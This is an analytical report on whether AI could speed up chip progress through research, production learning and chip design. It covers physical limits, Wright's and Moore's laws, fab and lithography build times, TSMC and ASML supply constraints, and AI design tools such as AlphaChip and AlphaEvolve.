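We reduce the figure from 5 to 3 because Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as salaries. Assuming that thinking makes up 60 percent of the research input, doubling the thinking alone brings three doublings of chip quality instead of five. If thinking made up only 30 percent, it would bring 1.5.

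The next step doubles r to account for the better AI models that more computing power makes possible. With twice the computing power, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers and also train a better model, so that each researcher gets more done. Davidson and colleagues assume that training a better model adds about as much as running more copies. Without this step, the last number in the table would be about 2, minus the deduction for physical limits. AI would then have to do at least half of the thinking in chip research before the loop could accelerate by itself.

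They put the odds that a fully automated loop would accelerate by itself at 65 percent, which is low given that their best guess is nearly 4 and anything above 1 is enough. This leaves about a one-in-three chance that the best guess is several times too high. That caution seems right, because the adjustments are mostly judgements, and a mistake in one of them, such as the value of thinking without experiments, could be large.

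### How much room physics leaves

For decades, engineers improved chips mainly by shrinking transistors. Smaller transistors switch faster and use less energy, and more of them fit on a chip. But the atoms in a silicon crystal are about a quarter of a nanometre apart, and the thinnest parts of today's transistors are only a few nanometres thick. Barriers that thin let current leak through. Since the mid-2000s, engineers have also been unable to lower the voltage much, because transistors don't switch off properly at very low voltages. More transistors in the same area therefore produce more heat, and cooling limits how many can work at once.

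Forethought estimates that chips of the current type could improve by about two orders of magnitude, or roughly seven more doublings. It estimates six orders of magnitude, or about twenty doublings, if new kinds of chips approach Landauer's limit. At room temperature, that limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules for each bit a computer erases. An H100 uses about 3.5 × 10^-13 joules for one 8-bit operation, roughly a hundred million times as much. But a multiplication has to erase many bits. If it erased a hundred, there would be room for about a millionfold improvement, which agrees with Forethought's estimate.

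These limits apply to energy, so chips could in principle keep getting cheaper even if they stopped becoming more efficient. A chip that draws 1,000 watts for five years uses about $3,500 worth of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the chip itself costs perhaps $35,000. If chips cost a tenth as much for the same computation but were no more efficient, the electricity would cost as much as the chip, and further price cuts would reduce the total cost less and less.

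If returns to research are high, it would also take less research to reach the limits. The next table shows how much cumulative chip research would have to grow to reach them.

| Returns to research | For a 100-fold improvement | For a millionfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 2 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

If returns (r) stayed at 5, two and a half times all the research ever done would exhaust the current type of chip. This is a reason to doubt that returns will stay that high until chips reach their limit. Close to a limit, even a huge research effort yields only small gains, so r has to fall below 1 before progress stops. No one knows how far from the limit r starts to fall. If it falls only near the end, AI could cause a short and very fast burst of progress. If r is already falling steeply, the historical average is a poor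 guide to the next ten years.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

Chips might also improve because companies make more of them. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built so far doubled. Wright's law is

C = B·x^(−w)

where C is the cost of one unit, x is cumulative production and B is a constant. The exponent w measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of x cuts them by 1 − 2^(−w), called the learning rate. With w = 0.32, for example, the learning rate is 20 percent. Moore's law, in a general form that covers any technology, makes cost depend only on the date:

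C = B·e^(−mt)

where t is time and m is the rate at which costs fall.

If Wright's law describes cause and effect, buyers can make chips cheaper by ordering more of them, but if Moore's law does, costs fall at the same rate however many they order.

Memory chips provide the most detailed evidence. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied 32 manufacturers and seven generations of DRAM memory chips between 1974 and 1992. They had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. They estimated that costs fell by an average of 20 percent each time cumulative production doubled, with estimates for individual chip types from 10 to 27 percent. They could not separate the effect of research done after production began from the effect of production itself.

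Most of the learning came from raising yields, the share of chips that work. As many as 90 percent of the chips in a new generation could be faulty at first, and with experience that could fall below 10 percent. Raising the yield from 10 to 90 percent cuts the cost of each working chip to a ninth. At a learning rate of 20 percent, that takes about ten doublings of cumulative production. After that, higher yields can do little more, because even a perfect yield would cut costs by only another 10 percent.

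Each new generation then starts with low yields again. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of the seven cases, and only slightly. If this holds for chips in general, production experience explains why a particular chip gets cheaper while it is on the market, but not why chips have kept improving for half a century. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that experience regularly carried over between generations of EPROMs, another type of memory chip. Because these two studies cover different products, they can't establish whether experience carries over for chips in general.

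Learning also takes deliberate work. According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, yields improve because engineers look for the causes of faults, and some of what they learn is lost when a company moves the process to another factory. AI might find the causes of faults faster, but it would still need data from real wafers. A later study of DRAMs, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects after accounting for companies making several products at once.

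Even moderate learning could make the chip-production loop accelerate. Suppose that spending on new chips is always proportional to the number already made, as it might be if those chips earned the money, and that the learning rate is 20 percent. Cumulative production then follows the general growth equation with an exponent of 1 + w, or 1.32. Each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the last, whereas without learning the doubling time would stay constant. With a fixed budget, the exponent is only 0.32 and each doubling takes longer than the last, so learning at this rate accelerates growth only if spending also rises.

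### Why history can't tell the two laws apart

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared the laws in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, using cost and production data they collected for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. For each year in the data, they fitted the laws to earlier years only and forecast later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but those from Moore's law were almost as good. The difference between the two was about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts from Wright's law were again only slightly better, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

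They perform alike because production of most technologies grows exponentially. If cumulative production is x = A·e^(gt), then Wright's law becomes

C = B·A^(−w)·e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with m = w·g. For chips whose cumulative production doubles every year while costs halve every two years, a statistician could say that costs fall by 29 percent with each doubling of production or by 29 percent with each year that passes. The data fit both descriptions perfectly.

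Even a close link between production and cost wouldn't show which causes the other, since people also buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains that a curve relating costs to production alone also counts everything research achieved as an effect of production. Bloom and colleagues' method counts all progress in chips as an effect of research, including whatever companies learned from making them. Adding a learning rate of 20 percent to an r_H of 5 therefore probably counts some of the same progress twice.

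### If output suddenly doubled

The two laws predict different costs when production departs from its trend. Suppose a company has made 100 million chips, and its cumulative production has been doubling every year. Its cost per chip has been halving every two years and is now $100. Demand then jumps, and from the next year on the company makes twice as many chips each year as it had planned.

| Years from now | Total made as planned (millions) | Total made after the jump (millions) | Cost under Moore's law | Cost under Wright's law |
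|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | 200 | 300 | $71 | $58 |
| 2 | 400 | 700 | $50 | $38 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,500 | $35 | $26 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 3,100 | $25 | $18 |

Under Moore's law, the jump in output makes no difference to the cost of chips. Under Wright's law, chips are 18 percent cheaper than planned after one year and 28 percent cheaper after four. The gap never exceeds 29 percent, because the larger output puts the company at most one doubling of cumulative production ahead of its plan. After that, costs fall at the old rate again.

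So a single jump in orders lowers costs without making progress any faster in the long run. Under Wright's law, lasting acceleration requires the growth rate of production to rise. If cumulative production quadrupled every year instead of doubling, costs would halve every year, and the chip would cost about $6 after four years.

A real version of this experiment took place during the Second World War, though not with chips. US factories suddenly had to produce huge numbers of ships, aircraft and vehicles because armies needed them, not because they had become cheap. Later in the war, output fell. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected data on more than 500 products. They describe a Ford armoured car whose output peaked after four months and then dropped sharply, while the labour needed for each car kept falling. This fits Wright's law,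 because cumulative production kept rising even as output fell.

Across all the products, about half of the fall in costs was associated with experience and half with the passage of time. For some products, experience made little difference. Some of the effect attributed to experience could also have come from research that expanded along with production. If chips resembled wartime goods, half of their improvement would have happened without any effort specific to chips, and the returns to chip research would be about 2.5 instead of 5. Welding ships is very different from making transistors, so this only roughly indicates how far off the estimate could be.

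### Whether the AI boom is such a test

The AI boom has so far done little to tell the two laws apart. The surge in chip sales in 2023 could have helped, because it came from new demand and not from cheaper chips. But sales have grown at a steady rate since then, and both laws give the same forecasts when growth is steady and exponential.

The early figures don't fit Wright's law well. The cumulative amount of AI computing capacity sold grew 3.9-fold in 2024 and threefold in 2025. Computation per dollar improved 1.2-fold in 2024 and, counting 8-bit operations, 1.7-fold in 2025. The implied learning rates are about 9 percent and 28 percent per doubling of cumulative capacity, so prices fell faster in the year when capacity grew more slowly. The likely reason is the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which engineers had designed years earlier. The figures also measure prices rather than costs,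 and during a shortage a manufacturer can learn a great deal and keep the savings as profit.

Measuring production in H100-equivalents makes this problem worse. If a new design doubles what each chip can do, the measured quantity sold doubles even when the factory makes the same number of chips. Higher production then appears to have caused the improvement, even though the better design caused the measured increase.

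Counting wafers would avoid this, but many of the wafers used for AI chips would otherwise have become phone processors. A factory that switches from phone processors to AI chips on the same manufacturing process gains no extra experience with that process. Chip companies have also raised their research budgets along with their output, so faster progress could come from either.

Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would be a better test of learning by making. Phones use little of either, so AI demand has increased how much factories physically produce. It would be good evidence for such learning if costs per package or per gigabyte fell faster when output grew faster, and if this effect were stronger in experienced factories than in newer ones with access to the same research. The study would need yields and production costs from TSMC and the three memory makers, but these companies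 treat them as trade secrets.

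## How quickly chip factories and their machines can be built

A new fab takes two to three years to build, TSMC's chief executive C.C. Wei told investors in January 2026. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes his estimate that the company's record spending would therefore add almost nothing to supply in 2026, a little in 2027, and a significant amount only in 2028 and 2029. Developing a new manufacturing process, building the capacity for it and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years, Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

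So if AI doubled the speed of chip research tomorrow, or customers doubled their orders, most of the extra chips would arrive years later. The strength of both chip loops depends on how much these delays can shrink.

### From an empty site to a running chip

A 2025 Epoch AI analysis found that between 2010 and 2020, US chip factories, or fabs, took about two and a half years to build. It estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years in total, including permits and other preparation. TSMC can be quicker in Taiwan. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the company's October call, reports plans for another 3-nanometre fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with volume production in the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, so TSMC probably had the site and permits already.

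After a fab's building is finished, technicians need more than a year to install the machines and get them working together. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, Wei said that construction of the second Arizona fab was complete. The company expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027. Lithography machines also take 12 to 18 months to arrive after a chip maker orders them, according to Epoch AI.

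Production then starts slowly, because many early chips are faulty. TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered high-volume production in late 2025. It accounted for only 3 percent of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third.

Even in a mature fab, an advanced wafer typically takes three to five months to go through its hundreds of steps, and packaging and testing take another month or two. Memory makers need cleanrooms much like TSMC's, so a new memory plant probably takes about as long to build as any other fab. Packaging is less demanding, and a packaging plant might take one to two years to build.

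The chips also need data centres and electricity. A large data centre typically takes one to two years to build, according to Epoch AI. But xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's planned Hyperion site, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, should take four to five years. Large US power plants have taken two to six years, and Epoch AI expects those that power AI data centres to take two to three.

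| Step | Duration | What AI could speed up without robots |
|---|---|---|
| Building a cleanroom | 2–3 years, plus permits | Design, permit applications, scheduling |
| Delivery of lithography machines | 12–18 months, longer in a shortage | Planning and testing at the machine maker |
| Installing machines and starting production | More than a year | Calibration |
| Raising the share of working chips | A year or more | Finding the causes of faults |
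| Processing a wafer | 3–5 months | Waiting time between machines |
| Packaging and testing | 1–2 months | Test programs |
| Building a memory plant | Probably 2–3 years | The same tasks as for other fabs |
| Building a packaging plant | Perhaps 1–2 years | The same tasks as for other fabs |
| Building a large data centre | 1–2 years | Design and scheduling |
| Building a large power plant | 2–3 years | Design, permit applications, grid studies |

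### Which delays overlap

Many of these steps can overlap. Suppose a company needs 24 months for a fab building, 15 for delivery of the machines, 15 for installation and trial production, 6 for the first large batch of chips, 18 for a data centre and 30 for a power plant. One after another, these steps would take nine years. If the company orders the machines early and starts the data centre and power plant immediately, the first large batch is ready to run after 45 months (24 for the building, 15 for installation and trial production, and 6 for the batch itself).

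Speeding up one step may achieve little. If builders finished the data centre in four months instead of 18, the company would still wait 45 months for its chips. If they finished the fab in 12 months instead of 24, the machines would arrive three months after the building was ready, so the whole project would take 36 months, only nine months less.

AI that works only on computers could help most where people now wait for decisions. Environmental reviews of US federal projects took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, and Epoch AI notes that companies can start on permits before they have the money to build. AI could also help find faults, but each test of a new idea may take months. If a wafer takes four months to make, engineers can complete only three full rounds of experiments a year. AI could choose better experiments and run more of them side by side, and engineers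 can inspect some wafers partway through. People or robots would still have to pour concrete and move machines.

### The shortage at the end of 2026

TSMC had no room for more machines in 2026. Chiam and colleagues explained in March that the company first had to build more cleanroom space, and they expected TSMC to fall short of demand for the next two years. Meanwhile, TSMC has been converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, and it plans to close two old fabs and use the space to support advanced production.

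By October TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction. It plans to build 13 wafer and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad. Four new 3-nanometre fabs should start production in 2027 and 2028, and the company expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. It budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for investment in 2026, about 50 percent more than in 2025, though part of the increase covers higher equipment prices. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so it would need to spend over $19 billion in the last quarter to reach even the lower figure, far more than in any earlier quarter that year.

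Packaging was a second constraint. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought the shortage was easing, partly because TSMC had planned its packaging capacity around its limited supply of wafers. But in July, Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing technique from Intel because it would let customers package more of TSMC's wafers. Testing equipment had also run short. In September, supply-chain sources told Chen that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging capacity.

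Like TSMC, memory makers lacked cleanroom space, and each new AI chip needs more memory than the last. According to Chiam and colleagues, Nvidia's Rubin has 50 percent more high-bandwidth memory than the first Blackwell chips, and Rubin Ultra will have roughly four times as much as Rubin. The newest generation of high-bandwidth memory takes nearly four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, up from three times. Ordinary memory has become so expensive that making it can be at least as profitable as making high-bandwidth memory, so AI chip companies may have to pay still more to persuade memory makers to switch to the high-bandwidth kind.

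The lithography shortage could last longer. In July, ASML was preparing to raise output of its most important machines by about 30 percent in each of the next two years without building new cleanrooms (Hsiao, 2026, *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*). By October, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, acknowledged that supply would fall short of demand in both years. KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, a Reuters story, says that ASML had planned to make 110 EUV machines a year by 2028, at about $200 million each, and was considering perhaps a dozen more. The first part of its new site in Eindhoven will not open until 2029.

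TSMC said in July that it expected no bottleneck in its expansion because it plans far ahead with equipment suppliers. This could be true despite ASML's shortage if TSMC has secured its machines and other buyers have to wait. By October, TSMC too described the supply of equipment as tight.

### Whether power is the tighter limit

Wei asked cloud companies whether they would have enough electricity for the chips they were ordering. They said they had started planning for power five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. In the autumn TSMC sent teams to inspect US data centres and their power supplies, and was satisfied with what they found.

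TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports a less optimistic view from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who said that some buyers of power transformers would have to wait until 2029 and that builders had started on only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts of data centres announced. These figures are second-hand, but the cloud companies also have a reason to appear ready, because a customer without a powered data centre for its chips might lose its place in the queue.

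A rough calculation shows why power could soon matter more. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres had about 1.1 kilowatts of power for each H100-equivalent. If newer chips do 35 percent more computation per watt each year and chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in 2026 would need about 27 gigawatts. Those sold in 2027 would need another 51 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of average US electricity use. The amount of power added for AI would have to grow about 1.85-fold each year. A company could have enough power for the chips it receives this year but not for those it receives two years later.

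### How 30 percent more machines can make far more compute

ASML's planned 30 percent growth, which looks slow beside the growth of AI computing capacity, refers only to new machines. The old ones keep working, so the world could make more chips each year even if ASML sold the same number of machines every year. The supply of AI chips can also grow faster than that of chips overall if most of the new machines make AI chips, and each wafer delivers more computation as designs improve.

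The next table uses ASML's original plan, which implies about 65 new machines in 2026. It assumes that 300 machines were already running at the start of that year and that 60 of them made AI chips. It also assumes that all new machines make AI chips and that computation per wafer improves by 40 percent a year. The starting figures are only illustrative.

| Year | New machines | All machines | Machines making AI chips | Growth in AI machines | Growth in AI compute produced |
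|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 365 | 125 | 2.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 2027 | 85 | 450 | 210 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 2028 | 110 | 560 | 320 | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |

The total number of machines grows by less than 25 percent a year, yet the output of AI compute more than doubles each year. This gap narrows as AI's share of the machines rises. If ASML kept raising its output by 30 percent a year, AI compute would eventually grow about 1.8-fold a year (1.3 × 1.4), doubling every 14 months. A dozen extra machines in 2028 would raise that year's growth only from 2.1-fold to 2.2-fold.

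Chip makers can also get more from each machine. ASML is upgrading machines that customers already own and introducing faster models. TSMC's improved 3-nanometre process uses EUV for far fewer layers than the first version. If a process needs 20 EUV exposures per wafer instead of 25, the same machines can handle 25 percent more wafers. Chip output can therefore grow faster than the number of lithography machines, although these gains cannot continue forever.

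### How much of the delay is caution

TSMC could have started building sooner. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the large cloud companies began spending far more on AI, but TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024. It rose 37 percent to $41 billion in 2025. Stratechery blames the earlier decline for the present shortage and says TSMC is slowing the AI boom.

TSMC had good reasons to hesitate. Nearly all of a chip manufacturer's costs are for buildings and machines, which lose value whether or not they are used. If TSMC spreads the cost of a $30 billion fab over five years, an unused fab costs it $6 billion a year. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real.

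TSMC can't reliably predict demand by adding up its customers' forecasts. In July its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that he believed each customer but not the sum of their forecasts. Even honest forecasts can add up to too much. If three chip designers each expect to win half of the same market, together they will order one and a half times as many chips as it can absorb. TSMC therefore checks the progress of data centre construction to make sure that its chips won't sit in storage.

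ASML is cautious too. It demands down payments that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, described as "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. It is also holding off on orders for 2029 and 2030 while it assesses whether customers will be ready and how much it can deliver.

Very roughly, TSMC hesitated for two years after ChatGPT's release, and the fabs it then began will take another two to three years. Caution would account for a little under half of the delay. It could disappear quickly if AI companies earned enough to pay for factories in advance, or if governments guaranteed the purchases. But construction would still take just as long, so even if chipmakers became confident in late 2026, they could not produce many additional leading-edge wafers in 2027.

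TSMC has already become bolder about investing. Wei said in October that the company did not want to leave business to others. On average, analysts expected it to invest about $75 billion in 2027, and the bank UBS predicted $90 billion.

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors' caution and construction time reinforce each other. Investors prefer to expand in steps and see how much each step earns before paying for the next. Larger steps take longer, because a company can rent a few thousand chips immediately but has to wait years for a new fab. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. If the trend at the time continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2030, but longer waits would delay this until about 2035.

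The slowdown had not begun by the end of that year, when OpenAI's data centres had three times as much power as a year earlier. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because the longest delays apply to much larger projects. Epoch AI itself thinks the effect could be only about half as strong.

### Whether a newcomer could build faster

Stratechery argues that TSMC will take larger risks only if it fears losing customers. Samsung and Intel are its nearest competitors. According to Chiam and colleagues, Samsung has won orders for some of Tesla's chips and joined Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, while Google and Amazon have begun to use Intel's packaging.

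However, switching manufacturers takes about five years, according to Wei. The designer has to learn the new process, make test chips and adapt its product, and then the factory has to prepare for volume production.

Musk's proposed Terafab, the most ambitious attempt to enter the industry, had not made a chip by October 2026. TSMC was then discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, and Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any shared factory. The Colossus data centre shows that Musk's companies can build very quickly, but they filled it with chips that already worked. A fab's owner has to produce working chips, and fast construction helps much less with that.

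A newcomer such as Terafab would also need EUV machines. While ASML is sold out, a company that buys 20 of them leaves 20 fewer for everyone else, so Terafab could change who makes the chips without much increasing how many the world makes. It would add more if it used the machines better than other companies, or if its orders persuaded ASML to expand further. ASML's new site will not increase the supply of machines before 2029.

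### Why building time rules out infinite growth

Ord's argument about generation time gives an exact test of whether a feedback loop can produce infinite growth. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the improvement from each. Then A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

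Both conditions are needed for A to reach infinity. Even equal improvements are enough if the total length of the rounds is finite, but if that total has no limit, A stays finite at every date however large the improvements are.

Chip factories fail the first condition if construction time can't shrink towards zero. In the model that Ord credits to Solomonoff, AI researchers need two years for the first doubling of chip speed, then one year, then half a year. Suppose that each new generation of chips also needs a new fab, which always takes two years to build.

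| Doubling | Research | Construction | Time for this doubling | Total time so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 2nd | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3rd | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| 4th | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 | 11.75 |
| 5th | 0.125 | 2 | 2.125 | 13.9 |

Each doubling takes less time than the last but always more than two years, because even infinitely fast research could only halve the original doubling time of four years.

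In this example, the researchers wait for each new fab before they continue. Suppose instead that they keep working during construction, and that the company starts a fab every two years using everything they have discovered by then. Each doubling in chip speed still doubles the researchers' pace. The best chips in use would be 2 times as fast as the original after four years, 4 times after six, 16 times after eight and 256 times after ten. After twelve years they would be about 17 million times as fast, if physics allowed it. Growth would never become infinite, but people would still have little time to adapt.

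The difference between 16-fold and 17-million-fold growth in about twelve years depends on whether engineers can develop many generations of chips without making any of them. Engineers now learn a great deal from real wafers, so most of those generations would have to wait for experiments. Existing fabs could run some of these experiments. Better simulations might replace others, and a fixed construction time would then slow growth much less.

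Construction could also get faster. If robots could build a fab and start production in weeks, the months that wafers spend in processing and packaging would become the main delay. If chips became twice as good every six months, they would improve a millionfold in a decade, which may be about as far as physics allows.

### Better chips from the same fabs

Some improvements in chips don't require a new factory. Ord lists better designs for current manufacturing processes as a separate feedback loop from better tools and methods for making chips. A fab can deliver finished chips about half a year after a design is ready, so a round of the design loop could be much shorter than one that includes construction.

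Nvidia's H100 (2022) and GB300 (2025) are made with closely related TSMC processes, so comparing them shows what redesign can achieve. A GB300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, but it contains two large processor chips where the H100 has one, so each of its chips does only about 1.25 times as many.

If AI cut chip design time from more than a year to a few weeks, and each redesign still made the chips 25 percent better, a new design every six months would raise computation per wafer by 56 percent a year. The gains would probably shrink after a few rounds, because a given manufacturing process limits how much redesigns can improve a chip. New designs also can't increase the number of wafers a fab makes. Repeated redesigns could bring rapid progress for a short time while companies build the next fabs, but they could not replace those fabs.

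Growth in the stock of AI chips could transform the economy even without accelerating. Suppose companies own about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and this stock then grows 1.8-fold a year, the long-run rate in the lithography example. After nine years they would own more than 10 billion. If an AI worker needs no more computation than a common estimate for the human brain, AI workers would then outnumber people. Running the chips would take about 800 gigawatts of electricity, even if chips became 35 percent more efficient every year. That is over one and a half times what the United States uses today, and utilities would have to start building most of the power plants years in advance.

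## How much of chip design and manufacturing AI can do

Better designs can improve chips without a new factory, and AI has advanced further in design than in any other part of the chip industry. In one test, an AI agent turned a 219-word description into the layout of a small processor in half a day. There is much less evidence that AI can develop new manufacturing methods. The chip-technology loop depends on both design and manufacturing, because the high estimates of returns to chip research include the budgets of companies that design chips, manufacture them and build the chipmaking machines.

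The work falls roughly into eight parts.

| Work | What it involves | Typical time to test an idea | Role of AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Deciding what a chip does and how its parts share the work | Hours to days | Demonstrations, and some use at Google |
| Circuit code | Describing the chip's logic in a specialised programming language | Minutes to hours | Demonstrations, early use at large companies, and a few circuits in Google's chips |
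| Checking | Finding errors before manufacturing | Hours to weeks | Early use at large companies |
| Physical layout | Placing and wiring the circuits | Hours to days | Parts of chips already in use |
| Process research | Developing new transistors, materials and manufacturing steps | Weeks to months | Faster simulations |
| Equipment design | Developing lithography and other machines | Months to years | Faster simulations |
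| Running a fab | Moving wafers, adjusting machines and tracing faults | Hours to months | Software does the routine work, and engineers supervise and repair |
| Building a fab | Construction and installing machines | Years | People do the physical work |

### AI layouts in Google's chips

Google has put AI-made layouts into its chips since at least 2020. Its AlphaChip system decides where to place a chip's large ready-made blocks, such as memory arrays. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the task to a game. The system starts with an empty grid, places one component at a time, and is rewarded according to the quality of the finished layout. After practising on blocks from older chips, it produces a layout in hours, where people need weeks or months. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 AlphaChip layouts in Google's TPU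 v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the later Trillium TPU, and 7 in its Axion processors.

Researchers disagree about whether Google's AlphaChip lays out chips better than older methods do. Google's 2021 paper in *Nature* reported layouts at least as good as those of human experts. Outside researchers tested the system and concluded that simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, did better. Simulated annealing tries small random changes to a layout. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a change that makes the layout worse, but it does so less often as the search goes on.

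Goldie and colleagues replied that the test had left out AlphaChip's main advantage, its training on earlier chips. They also said the critics had used too little computing power, stopped the training too early and tested on outdated manufacturing technology. In a blind comparison inside Google on 20 blocks of a TPU, AlphaChip had done better than one commercial program on 13 blocks and worse on 4, and better than another on 15 and worse on 1, with the rest tied.

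Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) answered most of these points in a later revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They used Google's pre-trained version of AlphaChip, gave it twice the recommended number of training rounds, and added designs for a 7-nanometre process. Annealing had the best score in six of nine tests on the measure that AlphaChip optimises, but AlphaChip's layouts had better signal timing than annealing's in six of the nine. Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six tests with large designs. AlphaChip used about 24 times as much processor time as annealing on one large design.

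These tests can't show how well AlphaChip works inside Google, where it is trained on the company's own chips. But Google could run the public benchmarks itself, as another critic told Communications of the ACM.

This dispute matters less to the feedback loop than its intensity suggests, because placing blocks is one step in layout and engineers had software for it long before AlphaChip. If simulated annealing does about as well with far less computing, ten times as much AI would barely improve this step.

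### From one circuit to a whole processor

Google has also used AI to change the circuits themselves. In its AlphaEvolve system, a language model proposes changes to a program, and automatic tests select the best ones for the next round. In 2025, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU. Google's designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct, but standard design software also found the same saving on its own at a later stage. The result showed that AI could safely edit a commercial chip's design, though the change did little to improve the chip.

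Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google regularly used the AlphaEvolve system to optimise its next TPUs. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described one circuit the system proposed as counterintuitive but efficient, and Google built it into the silicon. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had previously taken people months. Google did not publish how much power or chip area these changes save.

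Other developers have had AI do the whole design, from specification to layout. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent built by the startup Verkor. The agent received a short specification for a simple processor, a simulator to check its work against, and ordinary design software. In 12 hours it wrote the circuit code and the tests, fixed the errors it found, and reorganised the circuit to make it faster. According to the design software, the processor would run at 1.48 gigahertz, a little below the 1.6 requested, and perform about as well as a cheap Intel processor from 2011.

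Without its caches, the processor fits in a square 70 micrometres wide, which is less than 1/100,000 of the area of an H100's main chip. Verkor also used 7-nanometre design rules that are meant for research and that no factory manufactures to. The agent sometimes reasoned about circuit code as if it ran line by line, like software, although the parts of a circuit all work at once. When the specification set no limit on clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a noticeably slower design.

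In *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), Krishna and colleagues report that a rebuilt agent, helped greatly by new language models released in April 2026, could handle tasks 80 times larger than before. Starting from a research paper on compressing the data that language models keep in memory, it designed an accelerator for these models in about 80 hours. It laid out the design for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and tested it in simulation. Because few servers were available, it could test the design only on very short texts. The main bottleneck was human review of the agent's work.

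Analog circuits, which handle continuous signals, have traditionally been harder to automate. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), AI agents adapted an existing signal converter to an open 130-nanometre process, and it passed its final checks after about 19 hours. The agents also designed a clock circuit from a specification alone, which took about 52 hours.

Startups have announced more ambitious designs. In August 2026 Architect Labs presented Redwood, an AI accelerator that runs on an FPGA. The company's AI system designed and checked it in under two weeks from a specification by two people. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports on Frostbite, a processor with a new architecture. In tests before manufacturing, Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional processor, or 3.83 times on the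 15 programs without AI tuning. This is better evidence that AI can design an architecture than another standard processor would be, but the simple processor used for comparison is easy to beat.

### Chips that exist

None of these results comes from a newly manufactured chip, and manufacturing often exposes design mistakes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14 percent of chip projects succeeded with the first chips they manufactured and 75 percent ran late. The survey relied on companies' own reports, but it shows why a design that works in simulation is only part of the way to a product.

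Some designs made with language models have been sent for manufacture. *From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues, 2026) notes that an earlier project, Chip-Chat, produced a working chip through conversations with a language model. Mirfasihi and colleagues also ran a student contest in which language models wrote the circuit code. Two winning designs passed the final layout checks and were sent to be manufactured on a 130-nanometre process. Most of the students had never used a circuit language, but only 22 of 108 teams finished, and those teams also had mentors. The contest had no comparison group without AI.

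Jalapeño, a commercial chip that runs AI models, may be a more important case. According to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to reach tape-out, when a finished design goes to the manufacturer, compared with a usual design cycle of 18 to 24 months. But Broadcom already had years of experience with Google's TPUs, and it's unclear from the total how much time AI saved.

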